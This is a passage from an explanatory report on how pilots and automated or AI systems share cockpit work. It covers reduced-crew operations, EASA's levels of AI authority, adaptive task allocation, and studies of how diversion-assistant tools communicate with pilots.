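The study's finding applies only to current cockpits. Manufacturers had told the researchers that new aircraft would include systems to monitor the pilot and ease the workload, but had not explained how those systems would work, so the researchers could not assess them. The study therefore leaves open whether eMCO would be safe in an aircraft designed for it. Manufacturers have yet to show that it would be, and in aviation the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to change the rules.

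### The argument over smaller crews

Manufacturers argue that automation already handles most tasks in cruise, so a second pilot spends hours watching a flight that rarely needs two people. They also expect a pilot shortage. Boeing forecast in 2025 that the world would need about 660,000 new pilots over twenty years, though it would benefit from selling aircraft that need fewer pilots.

The survey supports the fatigue argument, since many pilots said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. One pilot taking a planned rest in a proper bunk could be safer than two exhausted pilots struggling to stay awake. But the pilot left alone may become more tired and bored, and Zon and Roelen could not say whether crews would be better rested overall.

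They also found no clear saving for airlines under present limits on working hours. Airlines could save money if regulators let crews work longer because they could sleep on board, but pilots in the A350 experiment worried about this. If a flight were legal only because both pilots had rested, a lone pilot might hesitate to wake a colleague early, because doing so could mean landing short of the destination.

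The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions in Europe, and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, oppose both eMCO and single-pilot airliners. They argue that the second pilot contributes to safety throughout the flight by catching errors and sharing sudden workloads, as well as by taking over in an emergency. They also regard eMCO as a commercial project and a first step towards removing the second pilot. Unions have jobs to protect, but the study supports their central point about cross-checking.

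EASA has responded by focusing its 2025 safety plan on improving two-pilot cockpits. The future "smart cockpit" it describes would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. Manufacturers would have to prove these benefits with data from normal two-pilot flights before EASA considered smaller crews. This would let them collect evidence while the second pilot is still there to catch the system's mistakes.

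As of early October 2026, there is no confirmed approval of eMCO or single-pilot operations for large airliners.

### One pilot for the whole flight

Single-pilot flying is common in small aircraft. Regulators have certified several light jets for one pilot, including the Pilatus PC-24 and the HondaJet, provided that equipment such as the autopilot is working. Regulators accept a higher risk in these aircraft partly because they carry few people.

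In US accident data from the 1980s, cited by Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, a second pilot clearly made a great difference when one pilot was incapacitated. Scheduled airlines recorded 51 pilot incapacitations, and the other pilot landed safely each time. Charter and other on-demand flights recorded 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The aircraft and operators also differed in other ways, and some small aircraft now have emergency landing systems.

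Single-pilot operations (SiPO) in large airliners would extend the problem of pilot incapacitation to take-off and landing, where even a few seconds without control can be fatal. The aircraft would need to detect incapacitation almost instantly, then abandon or complete the take-off, choose an airport and land. Such an aircraft could more or less fly itself, so the pilot would mainly handle unexpected events, after hours with little to do.

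One alternative is to carry a backup, such as a flight attendant with some pilot training. That person would need regular practice to be useful and would have to be on every flight, including cargo flights that carry no cabin crew today. These requirements would eliminate much of the saving.

### Moving the second pilot to the ground

From about 2012, NASA's Ames Research Center in California ran a series of simulations to see whether a person on the ground could replace the second pilot. Joel Lachter, Summer Brandt and their colleagues began by separating the two pilots of a crew so that they could talk but not see each other. The pilots managed the flights, but they preferred to sit together, and each was sometimes unsure what the other was doing.

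In the next study, eighteen crews dealt with difficult situations such as diversions, first with both pilots in one cockpit and then with one of them at a ground station. In some of the separated flights they had extra tools, including shared displays and a way to show who was responsible for a task. The pilots rated the ground arrangement mostly favourably but still preferred the ordinary cockpit.

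A ground operator who serves only one flight costs about as much as a second pilot and is harder to talk to, so the savings come from sharing one operator among many flights. NASA therefore studied what happened when operators joined a flight only after trouble had started. In the simulator, where operators had good displays and a working link, joining late did not prove critical.

A separate NASA study at Langley Research Center tested 36 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator with present-day equipment. Some flew as normal crews, some with one pilot resting and some alone. Pilots in all three arrangements overcame the failures they faced, but those flying alone reported much higher workload and rated safety and their own performance lower.

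These results suggest that a ground operator can help with many problems as long as the connection holds. The simulations provide much less evidence about the effects of a hacked or broken link. They also cannot show how alert an operator would be after months of uneventful shifts, or what would happen if two flights needed help at the same time.

### One operator, several aircraft

Engineers write "m:N" for operations in which m people supervise N aircraft. Suppose one operator supervises six air taxis, a 1:6 ratio. The operator learns that one taxi has a failing battery and must land within five minutes. Twenty seconds later, they learn that another taxi's landing pad is blocked and that it has enough power to hover for three minutes. Each problem takes two minutes to solve.

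If the operator finishes the battery problem first, the second aircraft gets its answer after about 100 seconds of waiting and two minutes of work, which is 40 seconds too late. If the operator switches to the blocked pad as soon as the alert appears, there is time to solve both problems. While the operator works on these two aircraft, nobody is watching the other four. The best choice depends on deadlines that the operator has to learn while the first alarm is still sounding, so a useful machine would rank the alerts and show how long each aircraft could wait.

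How often would this happen? Suppose, purely for illustration, that each aircraft needs human attention 2 percent of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that two or more of the six need it at a given moment is:

1 − 0.98⁶ − (6 × 0.02 × 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.006

That is about 0.6 percent of the time. With twelve aircraft and one operator, it rises to about 2.3 percent, so doubling the fleet makes the conflict about four times as common.

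Operators are less likely to be overloaded when they supervise aircraft jointly. If two operators supervise six aircraft each, at least one of them faces more than one problem at once about 1.1 percent of the time. If they jointly supervise all twelve, there are too few operators only when three aircraft need help at once, which happens about 0.15 percent of the time. The drawback is that one operator may have to take over an aircraft that the other has been following.

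The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that problems on different aircraft are independent. A thunderstorm, a software fault or a lost radio network can affect every aircraft at once, so each one needs a safe plan that it can carry out without help. Such a plan is easier to make for a small delivery drone, which may be able to land in an empty field, than for an air taxi with passengers.

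Regulators have therefore moved faster with drones. In the United States, the standard rules for small drones allow a pilot to operate only one at a time, but delivery companies such as Zipline and Wing have received permission for one person to oversee several. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, to replace many of these individual permissions.

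China has gone furthest in allowing aircraft to carry passengers without a pilot on board. Its regulator certified EHang's EH216-S, a pilotless two-seater, in 2023. In 2025 it allowed two companies to begin commercial passenger services, with staff monitoring the flights from the ground. The US company Wisk, owned by Boeing, plans to have each ground supervisor oversee up to three air taxis.

### Fighter pilots and uncrewed aircraft

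In military teams, the supervisor is in the air. A fighter pilot might send an uncrewed aircraft ahead to search an area with its radar, and that aircraft would plan its own route and avoid other aircraft. The pilot cannot steer it by hand while flying a fighter, so it needs more autonomy than a drone with a dedicated operator.

The US Air Force calls these machines collaborative combat aircraft. Its first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. In a separate demonstration that October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone. In December 2025, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with a missile over Australia while working with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft. These tests took place under controlled conditions and provide little evidence of how well a pilot could manage several such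 aircraft in combat.

Air forces also want uncrewed aircraft cheap enough to risk, so a commander may knowingly send one where it will probably be shot down. Enemy jamming can cut the link at any time, and the uncrewed aircraft must then continue, wait or return according to limits people set earlier. If the crewed fighter is shot down, another pilot or a ground station has to take command of aircraft that may be carrying weapons.

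## Dividing tasks and authority between pilot and machine

When a pilot is taken out of the cockpit, or one operator has to look after six aircraft, designers need a way to choose which jobs to hand to a machine. The oldest method compares people and machines job by job. In a 1951 report on US air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. Designers turned the Fitts list into a rule that each task should go to whichever does it better.

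### Why the Fitts list fails

The rule works well enough for a self-contained job such as holding an altitude, which an autopilot can do for nine hours more steadily than any pilot. Some entries on the list are out of date, since neural networks can now pick out a glider against a cloud, but the list could be updated. The bigger problem is that most cockpit jobs depend on each other.

Under the rule, a machine tracks the fuel because machines calculate better, and the pilot decides when to stop circling and land because people have better judgement. But the pilot needs to know how many minutes of fuel are left, and someone who no longer does the calculations may lose track, as the captain of the DC-8 over Portland did with the gauges in front of him. Splitting the work therefore creates a third job, telling the pilot about the fuel in time, which is not assigned to either the pilot or the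 machine in the list.

Neogi and colleagues add that the list treats human strengths and weaknesses as fixed, whatever the equipment. A pilot may do a task badly because the display is poor, and a better display might help more than handing the task to a machine. They also worry about failures that nobody planned for. They cite a study of major incidents that pilots kept from becoming catastrophes. Equipment malfunctions contributed to 55 percent of these incidents, and in over 45 percent of those cases, the crew had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction.

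Those crews had to improvise, which is rightly on the list as a human strength. But pilots improvise with what they have learned about the aircraft and the flight, and they learn much of it from routine work that would go to the machine under the list. Neogi and colleagues therefore want designers to check that an allocation preserves the pilot's ability to cope with surprises. Passing that check would sometimes require leaving the pilot a task that a machine could do better.

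### EASA's levels of authority

EASA's AI levels depend on how people and machines share authority. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which includes the power to carry out decisions. The paper has Levels 1 to 3, and EASA now places a Level 0 below them.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | What a person can override |
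|---|---|---|---|
| 0: background information | A person | A person | Nothing to override, because the machine only processes data |
| 1A: augmentation | A person | Normally a person | Nothing to override, because the machine only improves the information |
| 1B: assistance | A person, helped by the machine's suggestions | Normally a person | Any suggestion |
| 2A: cooperation | A person, or the machine under that person's direction | The machine, in its own tasks | Every decision and action |
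| 2B: collaboration | Both, with some decisions left to the machine | Both | Every action, at any time |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The machine | The machine | Selected decisions and actions, when an alert shows that safety requires it |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | The machine | The machine | Nothing, because no person takes part |

A diversion assistant could operate at any of these levels. At Level 0, it would sort weather data in the background. At Level 1A, it would deal directly with the crew, for instance by showing them how much fuel they would have left at each airport. At Level 1B, it would help with the decision itself by suggesting which airports to choose from. At Level 2A, it would also carry out decisions, so if the captain chose Lisbon, the machine would turn the aircraft.

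The difference between 2A and 2B is whether the captain approves the machine's decisions before it acts. At 2A the captain can check every decision. At 2B the machine might choose a way around a storm without approval and tell the captain what it was doing, though the captain could still stop the turn. At 3A a supervisor, perhaps on the ground, would step in only after an alert, and at 3B there would be no supervisor.

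The boundary between 1B and 2A is less clear than it appears in the table. According to one passage in the 2024 paper, the person carries out all actions at Level 1, but a later note allows some automatic action there. The paper also classifies a machine as 2A if it carries out a person's decision, such as setting up the aircraft for an approach. A diversion assistant that loads the new route once the captain accepts it could therefore be either 1B or 2A. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, which would make it 2A.

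A system also has one permanent level, set by the most it can do. If the assistant can renegotiate its tasks only over the ocean, it is still a 2B system when the aircraft is parked at the gate.

Pilots' unions object to the step from 2A to 2B. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European and international pilots' associations insist that people keep full control and accountability in all operations. The European association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, also warns against rules that could be read as "granting operational authority" to AI. A 2A system is compatible with that position if the pilot can check its decisions in practice, but a 2B system is not, because EASA describes the pilot's authority at that level as partial.

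### What the 2026 draft changed

The 2024 paper used "human-AI teaming" to mean all of Level 2. EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 did the same, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. But in June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which described Level 2 as "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". EASA's conference paper that September used almost the same phrase.

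The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which discusses the draft, applies "human-AI teaming" only to Level 2B. EASA's own wording is consistent with this but does not confirm it. The term has probably narrowed, and if so, a radio agent with a fixed list of jobs would no longer count as part of a human-AI team in EASA's vocabulary.

The definitions seem to have changed less. The post still separates 2A, where the machine serves the person's own goal, from 2B, where the person and machine share a goal. It separates Level 0 from Level 1 by whether the system has direct contact with a user. At Level 3, it describes remote oversight, in which a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate system monitors in place of a person.

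### Sharing a descent

EASA calls the full set of tasks that a design allows the machine or the human to take on the allocation scheme. The allocation pattern is the set of tasks each holds at a given moment. For a machine that manages altitude, the scheme might include the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot settings. Its pattern might include only speed in cruise, and the flaps as well in the initial climb.

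The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. At 2A the designers also set the pattern in advance, while at 2B the pilot and the machine can change it during the flight. Designers can still specify one 2A pattern for the climb and another for cruise.

If either member can do any of twelve tasks, there are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to divide them. Designers of a 2A system can pick five of these and test each one. Designers of a 2B system have to test many more, or limit which changes the team can make.

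EASA's example is a descent in which the pilot and the machine share the goal of managing the flight profile. The machine controls speed, using the throttle and the airbrakes (panels that rise into the airflow to add drag). The pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim and does not touch the throttle. EASA presents this as Level 2B, although the same division would suit Level 2A if it were fixed.

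The two jobs are closely linked, because an aircraft speeds up when its nose drops. With the engines idling and giving almost no thrust, its acceleration along the descent path is roughly:

acceleration = g × (sin γ − D/W)

In this equation, g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the angle of descent, and D/W is the aircraft's drag divided by its weight. Suppose drag is one seventeenth of the weight, a plausible figure for an airliner. The aircraft then holds a steady speed at about 3.4 degrees. If a controller wants a faster descent and the pilot steepens it to 5 degrees, the aircraft starts to gain about 32 knots a minute, so the machine extends the airbrakes. If they increase drag by half, they are just enough to stop the aircraft speeding up. At 6 degrees the aircraft gains about 19 knots a minute even with the airbrakes fully out, and the machine has no other way to slow it.

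At Level 2A, the machine reports that it has reached its limit and keeps the same tasks. The pilot has to raise the nose and tell the controller that the aircraft can't descend so steeply, or override the machine. At Level 2B, the machine could offer to take over attitude and trim for two minutes and balance speed against descent rate while the pilot talked to the controller. If the pilot agreed, the division of tasks would change, and the pilot could take those tasks back later.

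The scheme still limits what the machine can do. Lowering the landing gear would add a lot of drag, but if the gear is outside the scheme, even a 2B machine can only suggest that the pilot lower it.

### One holder for each task

EASA's paper has a rule that either the person or the machine may hold a task, but never both at once. Without it, a pilot and a machine both working the throttle could interfere with each other as easily as two pilots can on Airbus aircraft with sidesticks. If both pilots move their sticks at once, the computers add their inputs together, so one pilot pulling back can cancel out the other pushing forward. The aircraft warns them, and either pilot can press a button to take priority.

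Yet airline safety depends on two people attending to the same thing. When the first officer dials in an altitude, the captain checks it, and EASA requires that a pilot at Level 2A be able to cross-check every decision. The rule that each task belongs to either the pilot or the machine is compatible with cross-checking only if checking counts as a separate task. The machine's task is then to set the altitude, and the pilot's is to compare the setting with the clearance.

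This works in principle, but it depends on designers remembering to list the checks. A plan that assigns "manage speed" to the machine but omits "check the speed" complies with EASA's rule while understating the pilot's workload. The pilot also has to keep listening to the radio, because a check against the machine's transcript would miss anything the machine misheard.

### When one acts and another answers

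Some of these checks exist because the machine does the work while the pilot remains answerable for it. Neogi and colleagues call this an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one agent is authorised to act but another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent then has to monitor the one that acts.

One example is an electric air taxi, which cruises on its wings and lands vertically. Studies found these aircraft hard to control during the transition between the two, which led to proposals for an automatic hover mode. The machine would slow the aircraft, but the pilot would still be responsible for a safe landing. The pilot therefore has to know whether the mode has engaged, where it is set to stop the aircraft, and whether the aircraft is slowing quickly enough. A pilot flying by hand learns most of this from the controls and the view outside, but with the hover mode on,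 the pilot has to keep checking the displays.

Suppose the air taxi approaches at 30 metres per second, about 58 knots, and the hover mode slows it by 1 metre per second every second. The aircraft needs 30² ÷ (2 × 1), or 450 metres, to stop, so the mode engages 450 metres from the landing pad. If a fault cuts the deceleration to 0.8 metres per second every second, the aircraft will overshoot the pad by about 110 metres unless the pilot steps in.

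After five seconds, the air taxi is only about two knots faster than it should be, which is easy to miss. After ten seconds, the pilot would have to slow it by 1.3 metres per second every second to stop at the pad, and after fifteen seconds by 1.8. After twenty seconds, only 10 metres are left, which is too short a distance to stop in, so the pilot has to fly past. A pilot monitoring the hover mode therefore has to spot a difference of a few knots within about fifteen seconds on every landing.

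Other designs would give the pilot different things to monitor. Neogi and colleagues mention a mode that engages by itself below a certain groundspeed, which would require the pilot to notice when it took over. They also mention a mode that slows the aircraft to a chosen hover point. The machine would work out the stopping distance, and the pilot would mainly check that it had the right pad and that the pad was clear. This mode seems the easiest to monitor, since the pilot could do most of the checking before the aircraft began to slow. How well people monitor depends partly on the design, and Neogi and colleagues point out that the Fitts report called people poor monitors only when the monitoring is passive.

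EASA's Level 2 has this mismatch because, under the 2024 paper, the machine has some authority but the person remains accountable for the operation throughout. Anyone who claims that a 2B system reduces workload should therefore count the monitoring it adds.

### Who starts a change

A pilot may have time to monitor a machine during cruise but none after an engine fire, which is a good reason to let the division of work change in flight. Researchers call automation "adaptable" if the person starts the change and "adaptive" if the machine does.

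*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to do a task from the authority to change how people and AI share the work. This distinction is also useful in a cockpit. One machine might fly the whole descent but have no power to take over the radio. Another might do very little most of the time but reassign tasks whenever it classified the pilot as overloaded. The second machine is more likely to surprise the pilot, even though it usually does less.

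In 2006, Nathan Bailey, Mark Scerbo and colleagues compared the approaches in two experiments. Participants monitored gauges, managed resources and kept a target centred. In one experiment, the computer used their brain activity to decide when to take over the tracking. In the other, participants switched the automatic tracking on and off themselves. Those who did their own switching reported a higher workload and were less aware of the gauge settings. Because the experiments were separate, differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

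In 2012 Brian Kidwell, Gloria Calhoun and colleagues tested people supervising several simulated uncrewed vehicles. Either participants set the level of automation themselves or it changed automatically with their performance. Setting it themselves again increased their workload, but this time they noticed changes better and were more confident in their decisions.

Both experiments suggest that managing the division of work takes effort. Their results on awareness differ, perhaps because reading gauges and noticing changes are different skills, or because different signals triggered the computers to step in. Neither experiment tested airline crews. Calhoun argued in a 2022 article for leaving the choice with the person. An advantage of this is that pilots know who is doing what because they arranged it.

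But a pilot may be too busy to arrange anything. The lone pilot who accidentally switched off the A350's autopilot during a hydraulic failure took on the extra task of flying by hand while already handling the failure.

A machine that reassigns tasks on its own can keep switching them back and forth. Suppose it takes over the radio when the pilot's workload reaches 7 out of 10 and returns it when workload drops below 6. If the radio accounts for 2 points, taking it over lowers workload to 5, so the machine returns it, workload rises to 7, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, the gap between the two thresholds has to be larger than the workload the task adds. The machine also has to estimate workload correctly, which is difficult because a pilot who is sitting still may be thinking hard or asleep.

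Newer designs let the division of tasks change but differ in what guides the change. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) proposes that the machine's autonomy adjust continuously to the mission and the person's preferences, and that people and machines be able to intervene in each other's actions. For single-pilot airliners, the Chinese-language paper *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026) recommends a changing division of tasks over which the pilot keeps final control. These are design proposals, and they do not establish which approach leaves an airline pilot with less work or more awareness.

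For most of a flight, the safest compromise is probably for the machine to suggest a change and the pilot to accept it with one word or one button. The pilot then knows about every change without having to think of it first. This doesn't work if the pilot has stopped responding, because nobody would be flying the aircraft while the machine waited for consent.

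## How pilots and machines communicate

A pilot can safely accept a machine's suggestion with one word only if the pilot already knows what the machine is doing and why. Two pilots learn much of this about each other by watching. A machine has no hands or face to watch, so its designers have to decide what information it will give the pilot, when, and in what form. They also have to give the pilot a way to enter information the machine can't sense.

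### What each needs from the other

The pilot needs to know the machine's state, what it plans to do and why, and how confident it is. The pilot and the machine must also be able to make requests of each other. How much of this communication is useful changes from minute to minute, for example during a diversion.

Suppose a pilot flying from Tenerife to Munich is over the Atlantic, with a machine assistant that compares airports. Before anything goes wrong, the pilot needs to know that the assistant is working, how recent its weather reports are, and whether any airport within reach has a serious problem. Comments on every airport would be too much information.

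A passenger then develops chest pains. The pilot tells the assistant and needs a list of two or three reachable airports, with flight times and any obvious drawbacks. Full weather reports can wait. The assistant may also have to ask the pilot about hospitals near an airport. Shively, Lachter and colleagues point out in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* that in a medical emergency the pilot might know more about these hospitals than the machine does.

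An assistant's reasons and confidence matter most when the pilot compares the options. For example, Casablanca might be 40 minutes away and Faro 50, but fog could close Casablanca, and flying on from there to Faro would take another 40 minutes. Choosing Casablanca saves 10 minutes if it stays open and adds 30 if it closes, so it is quicker on average only if the chance of closure is below 25 percent. If the assistant recommends Casablanca without mentioning the fog, the pilot lacks the probability needed to compare the two airports.

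Once the pilot has chosen, the assistant should say what it is about to do, such as turn left towards Casablanca, and let the pilot check before it acts. It shouldn't explain again why Faro came second, because the pilot now has to talk to the controller and the cabin crew. If the fog forecast worsens, the assistant should speak up again, but it shouldn't interrupt just because a change in the wind has added twenty seconds.

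Shively and colleagues propose setting that threshold before the flight in a "working agreement" that states who does what and under which conditions. They also want the pilot to be able to propose an airport and have the machine estimate the fuel, arrival time and risk, which most current automation can't do. Their paper adapts crew resource management to machines but does not test the result.

### Chen's transparency model

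In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what a machine should show the person working with it. The model's three levels match the three parts of situation awareness.

- **Level 1** covers the machine's current state, goal and plan. The assistant shows that it is planning a medical diversion and proposes Casablanca.
- **Level 2** adds its reasoning, including the limits it had to work within. Casablanca is ten minutes closer than Faro, and its runway is long enough.
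- **Level 3** adds what it expects and how uncertain it is. The aircraft should land in 40 minutes, with a 15 percent chance of fog.

Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the levels in 2016. Thirty people directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software offered two plans and recommended one, which was not always the better plan. When the display covered more levels, participants chose correctly more often and trusted the software more, and their workload and response times did not rise. But they sat at a computer and had no aircraft to fly, so they had more attention for reading than a pilot would in an emergency.

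Chen's group later extended the model so that the person also makes goals and reasoning clear to the machine. The model is a good checklist of what to communicate, but it gives little guidance on when to communicate it. Level 3 also depends on how well the machine estimates its own uncertainty, and a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

### NASA's plays

NASA came to similar ideas after users complained about its experimental ground station, which recommended diversion airports and rated their risks. The five dispatchers and five pilots who tried it liked it, but one was "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing: weather, distance, or time" and so relied more on personal judgement.

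*Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes three design patterns. The first, transparency, lets people see the reasoning behind a recommendation. The second, two-way communication, lets them discuss goals with the machine and correct its priorities. The third leaves execution to a person, who can call a "play", a plan prepared in advance for a particular kind of event.

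The redesigned ground station had 13 plays, each for a particular event. When the operator selected a play, the route planner loaded a set of priorities for that event, and a checklist showed the operator's tasks in white and the machine's in blue. The operator could change the priorities with sliders and see how the recommendations changed. Only the operator could put a recommendation into effect.

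The sliders matter because a small change in priorities can change which airport the planner recommends. For example, a planner might score two airports from 0 to 1 on closeness and medical services. The nearer one gets 0.9 for closeness and 0.5 for medical services, and the farther one gets 0.7 and 0.9. If closeness carries 70 percent of the weight, the nearer airport wins by 0.78 to 0.76. At 60 percent, the farther one wins by 0.78 to 0.74. An operator who sees only the winner can't tell how little the scores differed.

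Four dispatchers and two pilots tested the station with and without the new features, each following about 30 aircraft and handling six diversions per session. They preferred the new version, and their ratings and eye movements both indicated a lower workload. The test involved only six people and introduced several features together, so it can't show which feature helped.

NASA then put the tools on a tablet in a cockpit simulator, where twelve airline pilots flew three 15-minute scenarios with them and three without. The pilots preferred having the tools, but their ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ between the two conditions. Yet according to the paper's abstract, pilots reported a lower workload. Twelve pilots may be too few to reveal a modest benefit, but their preference for the tools doesn't show that there was one.

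### The synthetic pilot

A machine can explain its actions well when asked and still be a poor partner if it never provides information without being asked. In an experiment published in 2018, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers studied this using software as one member of a three-member team.

The teams flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets on the ground, communicating by typed messages. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the speed and altitude limits. The pilot and the photographer then agreed on settings that suited the camera, and the photographer reported a good picture so that the pilot could move on. Ten teams had the software as their pilot, ten had a human novice, and ten had an experimenter who knew the task well. The navigator and the photographer were always human participants.

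Teams with the software scored about as high on missions as teams with a novice but dealt with each target less efficiently. Teams with the experienced pilot generally did best. Matching a novice was impressive for software of that period, but an airline would expect more of a first officer.

In a 2017 paper, Demir, McNeese and Cooke examined the messages, distinguishing "pushing" information (sending it before anyone asks) from "pulling" it (asking for it). Teams with the software did less of both than all-human teams. Across the teams, those that pushed more tended to have better awareness and performance. This is a correlation, and teams that were already doing well may have had more time to volunteer information. It is still plausible that pushing helps, because a photographer who has to ask for the altitude loses time while the target passes.

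These experiments are now outdated because the software understood only a narrow range of typed language. In some later studies, a hidden experimenter played the role of the machine.

Large language models have removed much of the difficulty of communicating with machines in ordinary language. In 2024 Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun tested language-model agents on 120 simulated conflicts between aircraft. The best version resolved all but one and explained its solutions in ordinary sentences. No controller or pilot took part, so the test did not show whether a person could use those explanations in time. A language model's stated reasons may also differ from the process that produced its answer. A model that writes fluently may still fail to give a busy colleague the facts they need next.

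### A finished answer or help along the way

Designers also have to choose how much of a decision the machine should work out for the pilot. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional pilots, nearly all first officers. Eight pilots used each of four versions of a diversion tool on a tablet.

The plain version listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, flight times and fuel. The recommending version also ranked them and labelled up to three as the best. The continuous version also ran during normal flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, but it never recommended an airport. A combined version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

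In one scenario, the pilots were about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. The tool recommended Hanover, which was a sensible choice, but many other flights bound for Hamburg would also go there. The tool had no traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
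|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the plain table and the recommendations was statistically significant. If hints and recommendations had the same effect, a gap at least as large as six against four would appear about 30 percent of the time. The experiment gives good reason to worry about finished recommendations, but it doesn't establish that hints are safer than recommendations. Hints also influenced pilots. The tool marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and some pilots who considered the runway perfectly usable still found the colour hard to ignore.

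The versions also affected how quickly pilots decided. After an engine failure near Geneva, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table, although the statistical evidence was weaker for the version with only recommendations. When a passenger had a heart attack on a flight from Tenerife, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with only recommendations, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

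Zhang and colleagues explain the heart-attack result convincingly. Many pilots who had watched the hints already had Casablanca in mind, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while pilots who were seeing it for the first time had to check it. The hints helped less after the engine failure because the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and the aircraft had flown on by the time they chose an airport.

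In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most useful thing about the tool was that it brought so much information together. Only three wondered why the tool had made a particular recommendation, but 17 wanted to know exactly what it took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. A clear label would often have helped these pilots more than an explanation of the algorithm.

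Some pilots suggested that the tool should withhold its recommendation until they had chosen. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about a favourite airport so that the first officer will give an independent opinion. The researchers did not test that version. They tested each pilot alone, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic at Hanover. The "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula, although it was probably about as opaque to its users as a trained model.

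### Getting to know a machine teammate

Pilots who have never met can work together because training on the same procedures gives them a shared mental model of the job. They need a similar model to work with a machine, including what the machine does badly, and they can learn some of it before a flight.

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared ways of introducing people to a machine teammate. They tested 60 people from a university, most of them regular video-game players. Each participant flew one aircraft in a surveillance game while a rule-based machine flew another. Twenty people first read a six-page description of the machine, twenty played a practice round with it, and twenty learned only how to give it commands. All 60 then played four rounds of four minutes each.

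Identifying enemy weapons was the dangerous part of the game, and the machine's aircraft could take more damage. People who had read about the machine or practised with it were quicker to give it that job. Those who had read about it often gave it all the dangerous work, which protected their own aircraft but made it impossible to finish early and earn a large bonus. Those who had practised were more willing to let the machine set its own priorities, but they reported more effort and frustration.

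The average scores were nearly the same, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for those with no preparation. On a three-question quiz about what the machine would do, the groups averaged 1.85, 1.84 and 1.50 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the later rounds, even the unprepared group had begun to send the machine after the weapons.

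Participants valued knowing how the machine chose its targets and what it was good at, but most found its exact formulas too complex to use. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation, a sensible combination that they did not test. Preparation probably matters more in a cockpit than in their game, because a pilot needs to know how the machine behaves before the first emergency.

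### EASA's operational explainability

The European regulator, EASA, wants explanations that suit the person using the system. Its 2024 concept paper uses "operational explainability" to mean giving users understandable information about how a system reached its result, which is separate from the technical explanations that engineers need. EASA sees no need for special explanations at Level 1A, where AI only improves the information on a display, but expects them from Level 1B upwards.

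An explanation should be clear, valid, timely, detailed enough and relevant. EASA considers an explanation relevant if it lets the user judge whether the decision was appropriate. For example, "Casablanca is the nearest airport with a long enough runway, and fog is unlikely" would be relevant, unlike a list of a neural network's internal weights.

When a machine should inform the crew depends on the action. A machine that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before lowering it, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the full explanation can wait until afterwards or until the pilot asks. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as a kind of advance explanation. If the system is operating in unsafe conditions during flight, the crew should find out early enough to act.

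EASA's guidance suggests that the amount of detail in an explanation should depend partly on how much the user trusts the system, since a trusting user may accept a shorter one. This seems risky because a pilot who trusts the machine too much would then get the least information to help them spot a mistake. It would be safer to adjust the detail to the time available and the pilot's experience, and always to include the main reason for doubt.

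### Voice, text, displays and touch

The same message can help or distract the pilot depending on how it is delivered. EASA discusses speech, visual displays, gestures and touch. The table below combines its advice with some practical limits of each channel.

| Channel | When it helps | Problem under high workload |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | The pilot's hands and eyes are busy | It competes with the radio, and noise or stress can defeat speech recognition |
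| Text | The pilot needs exact values or wants to reread a message | Reading takes the eyes off the flight, and typing is slow |
| Map or symbols | The pilot is comparing options | Clutter can hide an important change |
| Touchscreen | The pilot only has to confirm something | Turbulence makes it hard to press the right spot |
| Vibration | The pilot's eyes and ears are both busy | It can attract attention but conveys little detail |

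Voice is slow, though it seems the natural choice for a teammate. At 150 words a minute, a 50-word explanation takes 20 seconds, and the pilot may miss a controller's call meanwhile. The voice system in NASA's ground station talked over its users and was unreliable, and people made little use of it. EASA wants machines to take turns in conversation and interrupt only for something more urgent.

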